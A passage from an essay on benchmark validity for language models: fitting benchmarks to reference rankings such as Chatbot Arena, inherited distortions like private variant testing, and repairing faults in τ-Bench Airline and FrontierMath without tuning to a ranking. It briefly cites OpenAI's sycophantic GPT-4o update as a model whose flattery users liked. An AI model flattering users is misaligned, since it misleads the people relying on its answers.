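Fitting can also change what a benchmark appears to be about. Gutierrez and colleagues tested a deliberately hard case. They took the ranking of models on a physics test as the target and gave BenchAlign 1,679 questions from six other tasks, only one of which, on difficult geometry, had much to do with physics.

Instruction-following questions far outnumbered geometry questions among the tenth of questions with the largest weights, positive or negative. One of the most heavily weighted questions asks where a teacher called Madison would look for her missing gradebook, and another asks for a rap that avoids the words "yo", "check" and "peace". Several geometry problems had weights close to zero.

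Fitting the weights still brought the results closer to the physics ranking. Two unlikely tasks, on sports and on keeping track of three shuffled objects, had a combined correlation with that ranking of about 0.15 before fitting and 0.48 afterwards. The fitting also favored questions consistently. When the researchers repeated it with different random seeds in another experiment, about 86% to 91% of the most heavily weighted questions stayed the same.

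Gutierrez and colleagues interpret this as evidence of hidden relationships between tasks. Some of these questions may use abilities that also matter in physics. But they may just as well separate recent, capable models from older ones, which would predict a ranking on almost any subject. Either way, someone inspecting the benchmark would never guess that it was supposed to rank models by physics ability, and could not judge from the questions whether it still did so for a new kind of model. A designer who fits a benchmark this way gives up most of its face validity in exchange for agreement with the chosen ranking.

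### If the target is good, why fit anything?

Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that fitting requires a reliable target ranking, and that someone who already has one may not need a new benchmark. They say they designed BenchAlign to study why benchmarks fail to match real use, not as a finished product.

A consumer might have a reliable ranking of some models and want to predict where new ones would rank. Asking people to compare every new model is slow and expensive, while running a fixed set of questions is cheap. Fitting a benchmark to the existing ranking would therefore save money if it took few enough human judgements.

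Fitting a benchmark to engineers' opinions of models looks difficult at present. Ordinary fitting needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, and no company's engineers have opinions on that many models. The number of questions is easier to reduce, since a first step that removed redundant ones left 1,500 with little or no loss of accuracy.

The paper also reports that as few as 10 or 20 models can be enough, but the way they were chosen is a reason for caution. The researchers listed the training models by size, fitted a benchmark to each small group of neighbours on the list, and looked for the group whose benchmark best ranked the held-out models. They call this an oracle experiment because nobody could choose the group that way in practice. The experiment also repeats Cureton's procedure with groups of models in place of tags, so the best group will look good partly by luck.

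The best group for the GPT-2 ranking of models above 30 billion parameters was ten models averaging less than 0.4 billion, which looks like luck. In a different experiment, which used the ArmoRM helpfulness ranking, benchmarks fitted only to the smallest models ranked large ones no better than chance. The researchers tried to identify good groups in advance from the models' family and generation, but couldn't.

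### Benchmarks judged by Chatbot Arena

Most designers who want their benchmark to agree with a reference ranking don't calculate weights to make it agree. For several years their favourite reference was the LMSYS Arena, also called Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Collecting votes takes time, so researchers built faster automatic benchmarks and presented agreement with the Arena as proof of quality. Three benchmarks from 2024 show how checking a benchmark against a ranking can overlap with fitting it to that ranking.

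In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues describe Arena-Hard. They used language models to pick 500 specific, complex and demanding requests from 200,000 that people had typed into the Arena. Another language model compares each new model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. They report a correlation of 98.6% with human preference rankings. This counts as validation because they chose the requests for their quality, not for how well each one reproduced the Arena's order, so the correlation could have been low. But the requests came from the Arena's users, and the Arena's team built the benchmark. If those users ask for an unusual amount of help with code, models that are good at code will place higher in both rankings, and we can't detect that bias from the rankings' agreement.

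AlpacaEval also uses a language model to compare answers, and this judge was known to tend to choose longer ones. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Yann Dubois and three co-authors fitted a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, and used it to estimate which answer the judge would have chosen if both were the same length. The correction raised the correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

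This benchmark does involve fitting, but the regression is fitted to the judge's choices without using the Arena's ranking. The reason for the correction was also independent of the Arena, because the judge was plainly rewarding length. The best evidence for the correction doesn't involve a ranking. When the researchers told the same model to be brief or wordy, its original score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. A benchmark of answer quality should not depend so heavily on one instruction about length, whatever the Arena's voters think. If the researchers had instead tried many corrections and kept the one closest to the Arena, the rise to 0.98 would have been much weaker evidence for the correction.

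The third benchmark, *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues), takes its questions from existing tests with fixed answers. The researchers collected real questions from the web and looked for the most similar ones in those tests, so that the mixture would resemble what people ask. They report a correlation of 0.96 with the Arena at about 6% of the time and cost of running the knowledge test MMLU. Matching questions by content doesn't directly copy the Arena's ranking, so this correlation is also mainly validation. A designer could still fit the benchmark by hand, by choosing which websites and tests to include partly to raise the correlation.

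None of the three searches directly for weights that reproduce the target, as BenchAlign does. But selection can happen even if no designer does anything wrong. Suppose 20 teams each build one benchmark and test it once against the Arena. If researchers adopt the one with the highest correlation, the field has tried 20 versions and kept the best, so that correlation is likely to be too high. Vul and Pashler describe publication bias in the same way, as the selection of whole experiments by their results.

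### Inheriting the target's distortions

A reference ranking reflects more than the quality people want to measure. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of 27 results inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good. If the random error in a rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 identical variants would come out about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would shrink this inflation, but a company with many attempts would still have the advantage of being able to find the variant whose style most pleases Arena voters.

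The companies also had unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's results on Arena-like requests by up to 112%, without a matching gain on MMLU. The Arena's operators disputed parts of this analysis, and the experiment doesn't show how much any company actually gained from the data. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can rise in the Arena's ranking without getting better at much else.

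The researchers measured that 112% gain on Arena-Hard, so training on the Arena's data raised scores on a benchmark built from the Arena's requests. Anyone who used Arena-Hard to check whether a model deserved its high Arena rating would have been falsely reassured.

Deliberate fitting makes this worse, because the designer is now rewarding every match with the reference, including the matches with its errors. Suppose the Arena's ratings consist of a model's real quality plus an unrelated bonus for style and private testing, and that the bonus varies half as much as the quality does (in standard deviations). A perfect measure of quality would then have a correlation with the ratings of only

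1 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

A designer who insists on 0.98 would have to reject the perfect benchmark and adjust it until it also measured some of the bonus. Beyond a certain point, closer agreement means a worse benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl distrusted too close a match between church attendance and attitudes to the church for the same reason. Nobody knows where that point lies for the Arena, because finding it would require a separate measure of quality.

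### A case for fitting

Fitting a benchmark to a chosen ranking isn't wrong in itself. If a software company's engineers spend a month trying out each new model, a quick set of questions that predicts their verdict would be worth having. The company needs to know which models its engineers will want to use, and their preferences are by definition the right target for that. The questions have to predict those preferences, which psychologists call criterion validity, but they don't have to measure "programming skill", which would be construct validity.

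A benchmark's label should match its use. The company can test the claim that its benchmark "predicts the preferences of our engineers, as of June". But if it publishes the same ranking as a measure of programming skill, other buyers will take the agreement with expert opinion as independent support, even though the company built the benchmark to produce that agreement. The ranking would be even less useful to a regulator, because engineers who like a model may never have tried to make it do anything dangerous.

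The tool also has to predict the verdict on models the company left out of the fitting, preferably newer or larger ones. The verbosity results show why leaving out a random selection of models isn't enough. The company should also compare the tool with something simple. BenchAlign beat the best single task by a wide margin on one helpfulness ranking but only barely on the other, where a sensible company would use the single task instead.

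A tool that passes all these tests is still only as good as the preferences it predicts. For example, scores from a benchmark fitted perfectly to the opinions of the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would have supported releasing it.

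## How to act on a failed check without tuning to it

A designer can avoid tuning to a surprising ranking by using it only to decide where to look for faults, and by changing the benchmark only for a reason that would hold whichever model gained. Ignoring every surprising ranking would also avoid tuning, but it would leave real faults in the benchmark. One way to check a reason is to write it down without mentioning any model or its rank. "The grader rejects correct repairs" can be written this way, but "the tasks undervalue what our best-known model is good at" cannot, because it depends on a particular model.

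### Two ways to raise a model

Suppose five models, P to T, attempt the 50 repair tasks. Engineers who know the models expected S to come second, but it comes fourth, with 46%.

The designer reads transcripts from all five models, passes as well as failures. On several tasks, the grader compares the repaired program's output with the expected text character by character, so it rejects correct output that ends in an extra blank line. The instructions never mention blank lines, and S often adds one. The designer makes the grader ignore them and regrades all 250 saved runs. Eight failures become passes: six for S, one for Q and one for R.

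After the repair, S moves up to third. The engineers expected it to come second, but the designer has fixed the fault and has no reason to make further changes. The repair would have been equally justified if it had helped S's rivals.

A less careful designer starts from the ranking. S passed 13 of the 20 tasks whose bug spans several files, more than any other model, but only 10 of the 30 single-file tasks. The designer leaves the grader alone and raises the weight of the multi-file tasks until S comes second, which happens at any weight between 2.5 and 3.

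| Model | Single-file passes (of 30) | Multi-file passes (of 20) | Original score | Grader repaired | Multi-file weight 2.6 | Multi-file weight 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 22 | 9 | 62% | 62% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Q | 20 | 9 | 58% | 60% | 52.9% | 53.7% |
| R | 18 | 9 | 54% | 56% | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| S | 10 | 13 | 46% | 58% | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| T | 14 | 6 | 40% | 40% | 36.1% | 36.7% |

Multi-file bugs may matter more in real work, but that doesn't explain why the designer should give them a weight of 2.6 in particular. A weight of 2 would leave S level with R, and a weight of 4 would put S first.

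Reweighting can be legitimate if the weight comes from evidence other than the failed check. Suppose the company's records show that 60% of last year's bugs spanned several files, compared with 40% of the benchmark's tasks. Giving each multi-file task a weight of 2.25 corrects the mix, and S comes third. A designer who uses this method has to accept the resulting ranking, whatever it is.

If the transcripts contain no fault, S's low rank could be bad luck, since each score has a standard error of about 7 points. More attempts would help to test this, but the designer should fix their number in advance and run them for every model. Stopping as soon as S overtakes Q would be another way of tuning to the check. If S is still fourth after the extra attempts, the designer should publish the ranking and mention that the engineers disagree with it.

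### The search for flaws in τ-Bench Airline

Even correct repairs can bias the scores if the designer looked for only one kind of fault. Kirgis and colleagues began their search of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, by looking for two warning signs: a success rate below 5% across all agents, and a higher failure rate among more capable agents than among weaker ones. Two language models then read failed runs and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Together, the models flagged 39 of the 50 tasks, and people confirmed flaws in 25 of those 39.

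There is good reason to believe the flaws are real. Anyone can compare an answer key with the airline's written policy, and the comparison doesn't depend on which agent benefits. The human reviewers also rejected 14 of the 39 candidates, so they weren't simply removing everything that agents failed.

But excluding these tasks was almost certain to raise the scores, since they had contributed almost nothing to the original average of 20.8%. Excluding any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass five times out of five would have roughly doubled that average, even if the tasks had all been fair but hard. So evidence that the tasks were flawed has to come from the policy, the database and the instructions, not from the doubling.

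The search could not have found faults that help agents. The language models' rubric told them to stop as soon as they saw that a run wasn't marked as a failure, so an undeserved pass could never lead to a flag. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model deserves to pass 60% of each of these kinds:

- 80 sound tasks, of which it passes 48.
- 10 tasks with a wrong answer key, of which it passes none.
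- 10 tasks with a grader that accepts anything, of which it passes all 10.

Its score is 58%, close to the true value of 60%. A designer who investigates only failures will find the ten wrong keys and exclude those tasks, which raises the score to 58 out of 90, or 64%. This corrected score is further from the true value than the original, even though every excluded task was faulty. Excluding the ten lax tasks as well would bring the score to exactly 60%.

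The second warning sign, more capable agents failing more often, already involves a reference ranking. A task that reverses the expected order may have a wrong answer key, or it may test something that the more capable agents do worse. Dropping such tasks for their order alone would automatically bring the benchmark closer to the reference. Kirgis and colleagues had a separate reason for each exclusion, but a fault that favoured the more capable agents would have looked normal and gone unnoticed.

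An audit of randomly chosen tasks would help with both problems, provided that reviewers read passed runs as well as failed ones. It would also show how well the warning signs predict faults. Suppose reviewers find faults in 10 of 20 suspicious tasks. If they find faults in only one of 20 random tasks, it makes sense to concentrate on the suspicious ones. If they find faults in nine of the random tasks, the whole benchmark needs an audit.

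### The correction of FrontierMath

Random sampling removes the bias in where people look, but they can still miss faults in the samples they check. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, which an automatic grader checks.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before the benchmark's launch, and that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI later put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

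Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right, but held back corrected scores until people had completed a thorough review. The new version came out on 12 June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows how many problems were corrected and how many were removed.

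| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

If the error rate was already about 42% in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. This is a rough estimate because the benchmark has changed since then, but it suggests that an audit of very hard problems can badly underestimate the error rate even when the problems are sampled at random.

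Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, ranked first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Because the order barely changed, a comparison with a reference ranking would probably not have prompted the correction.

The errors mattered more for conclusions about how hard the problems were. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that about 30% of the problems were beyond the models of the time, for whatever reason. It subtracted 10 points for errors and concluded that 20% were probably too difficult. The later audit found errors in 42%, so errors could have accounted for the whole 30%.

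The correction follows the rule fairly well. A wrong answer in mathematics is wrong whichever model gains from fixing it, and the review covered all four tiers, not just the problems that one disappointing model failed. Its weak point is that the AI reviewer is likely to miss a mistake it shares with the answer key, because it can most easily question the key when its own answer is different. People who check only the flagged problems won't find those mistakes either. The review may therefore have been better at finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

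### Safeguards and their costs

Designers can usually think of a defensible reason for a change they already want, so procedures that don't depend on their good intentions are worth the extra effort.

The easiest safeguard is to write down the expected order of the models in advance. The designer should also state what they will do if the prediction fails, such as reading 20 random transcripts from every model. The prediction may still be wrong, or cover so few pairs of models that it will hardly ever fail, but readers can see both weaknesses.

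Readers who don't know which model produced a transcript, or what score it received, can't favour the expected winner. The designer removes the names and grades, and the readers decide whether each run deserved to pass before they see the grader's verdict. Preparing the transcripts takes time, and readers may still recognise a model by its habits. Readers also need context to judge a run, so a designer who removes too much may cause new mistakes.

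Applying a repair to every model can be nearly free or expensive, as the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* illustrates. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it had saved. The five entries whose scores rose were all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The repair was justified because the grader had been wrong, though it may look suspicious because OpenAI funded the benchmark.

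The other fault was in the problem's wording, so the models had to try again. Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. The tier has 48 private problems, so solving one more adds about 2 percentage points to a model's score. The cut-off saved money and probably made little difference to the leaders, but a model just below it could not gain those points.

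Two months earlier, Epoch AI had made a larger change that raises the same difficulty. Models were increasingly running out of tokens, so it gave them ten times as many and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. Comparing those results with older models' scores from the smaller allowance would exaggerate how much models had improved.

Publishing the old and new scores together lets readers see what a correction did. Epoch AI has kept the old version of FrontierMath online, labeled as old, but people might compare scores from different versions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, both on the old version. Fable 5's 87% and 88% come from the new version, so the differences reflect changes in both the model and the benchmark. Separating those effects would require running the same model on both versions.

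Held-out material can reveal whether a good result depends on what somebody saw during development. OpenAI has access to much of FrontierMath, including the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the old Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI withholds the rest. On those tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems that were not held out and 42% of those that were. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems that were not held out and 55% of those that were. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Only 20 Tier 4 problems were held out, and with a set that small, a real advantage can go undetected or a false one can appear by chance.

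To check a benchmark's ranking, the designer would hold out some models and not look at how they rank until the tasks and grader were final. This leaves less evidence to use during development, which is a problem if only ten models exist.

A benchmark is harder to tune to several reference rankings than to one. Reweighting it to match the engineers' ranking may move it away from the customers' ranking, and the designer then has to explain why the engineers are the better guide. The rankings need to come from different sources, because three rankings by people who read the same leaderboard provide little more evidence than one.

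### Using held-out models more than once

Held-out models lose their value if the designer keeps consulting them. Suppose two versions of a benchmark agree equally well with the reference on the development models, and the designer keeps the one that agrees better on the held-out models. After 20 such choices, the designer has fitted the benchmark to the held-out models too, even without calculating any weights from them.

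In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a way to limit this, called the reusable holdout. The designer never sees the held-out results directly. A program stands in between and answers questions about them:

1. The designer submits a version of the benchmark, and the program calculates its agreement with the reference on the development models and on the held-out models.
2. If the two figures are close, the program returns only the development figure. The designer learns that there is no large gap and nothing else.
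3. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, the program stops answering.

Suppose the program treats a gap of up to 0.05 as close. For a version with an agreement of 0.90 on the development models and 0.87 on the held-out ones, it returns 0.90. For a version with 0.97 and 0.70, it might return 0.72, which warns the designer of overfitting without revealing the exact figure. The program also adds noise to the 0.05 limit so the designer can't work out the hidden figure by submitting many nearly identical versions.

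The method's guarantees come from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Here it limits how much any one held-out data point can affect the answers, so the designer can't learn much about the random quirks of that sample. The method allows a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal a large gap.

The guarantees work best for averages over thousands of independent data points. With ten held-out models, each accounts for a tenth of the average, and enough noise to hide one model's contribution would also hide most of the disagreement the designer wants to measure. The method is better suited to held-out questions or to collections as large as the 4,364 open models used to test BenchAlign.

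With few models, a cruder limit is to allow only a small number of yes-or-no answers, such as whether the correlation reached 0.9. After k such answers, the designer can have ended up with at most 2^k different final versions. If a worthless version has a probability p of passing by luck, the chance that the final version is worthless and passes anyway is at most

2^k × p

For ten models and a required correlation of 0.9, p is below 0.001. The limit is still below 0.8% after three answers, but it rises to almost 13% after seven, and after ten the formula guarantees nothing. Telling the designer the actual correlation each time would weaken the protection much faster.

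### Does looking already influence the designer?

A designer who has seen a reference ranking knows which results would look right, and will search harder for faults when the results look wrong. A sceptic could therefore object that all this comes too late, and would be largely right even if every repair is sound.

Searching every model's transcripts equally for grading faults matters as much as having a good reason for each repair. Suppose each of the five models on the repair benchmark has lost three passes to grading faults, with different faults for each model. The designer is surprised only by S, reads only S's transcripts and repairs its three faults. S gains 6 points and may wrongly overtake another model. Checking all five models the same way would have raised every score by 6 points and left the order unchanged.

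Refusing to look at the ranking would not remove the risk of tuning, because designers use these models every day, know their reputations and already have a ranking in mind, whether or not they write it down. Some faults also affect one model much more than others, and a surprising rank may be the first sign of such a fault. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

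Dividing the work limits the influence of the reference ranking. One person sees the rankings, picks the suspicious tasks and mixes them with an equal number of random ones. Other people, who don't know which tasks are which, read runs from every model and record their verdicts before anyone calculates a new ranking. The reference can still affect which tasks they examine, but it has much less effect on what they decide.

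Once a designer has used a reference ranking to search for faults, the benchmark's agreement with that ranking is partly a result of the search, and the designer shouldn't present it as independent support. The designer should report every reference consulted and the changes considered, including those rejected. The final comparison needs a reference that nobody used during development. Such references are scarce because each can be used this way only once or a few times.
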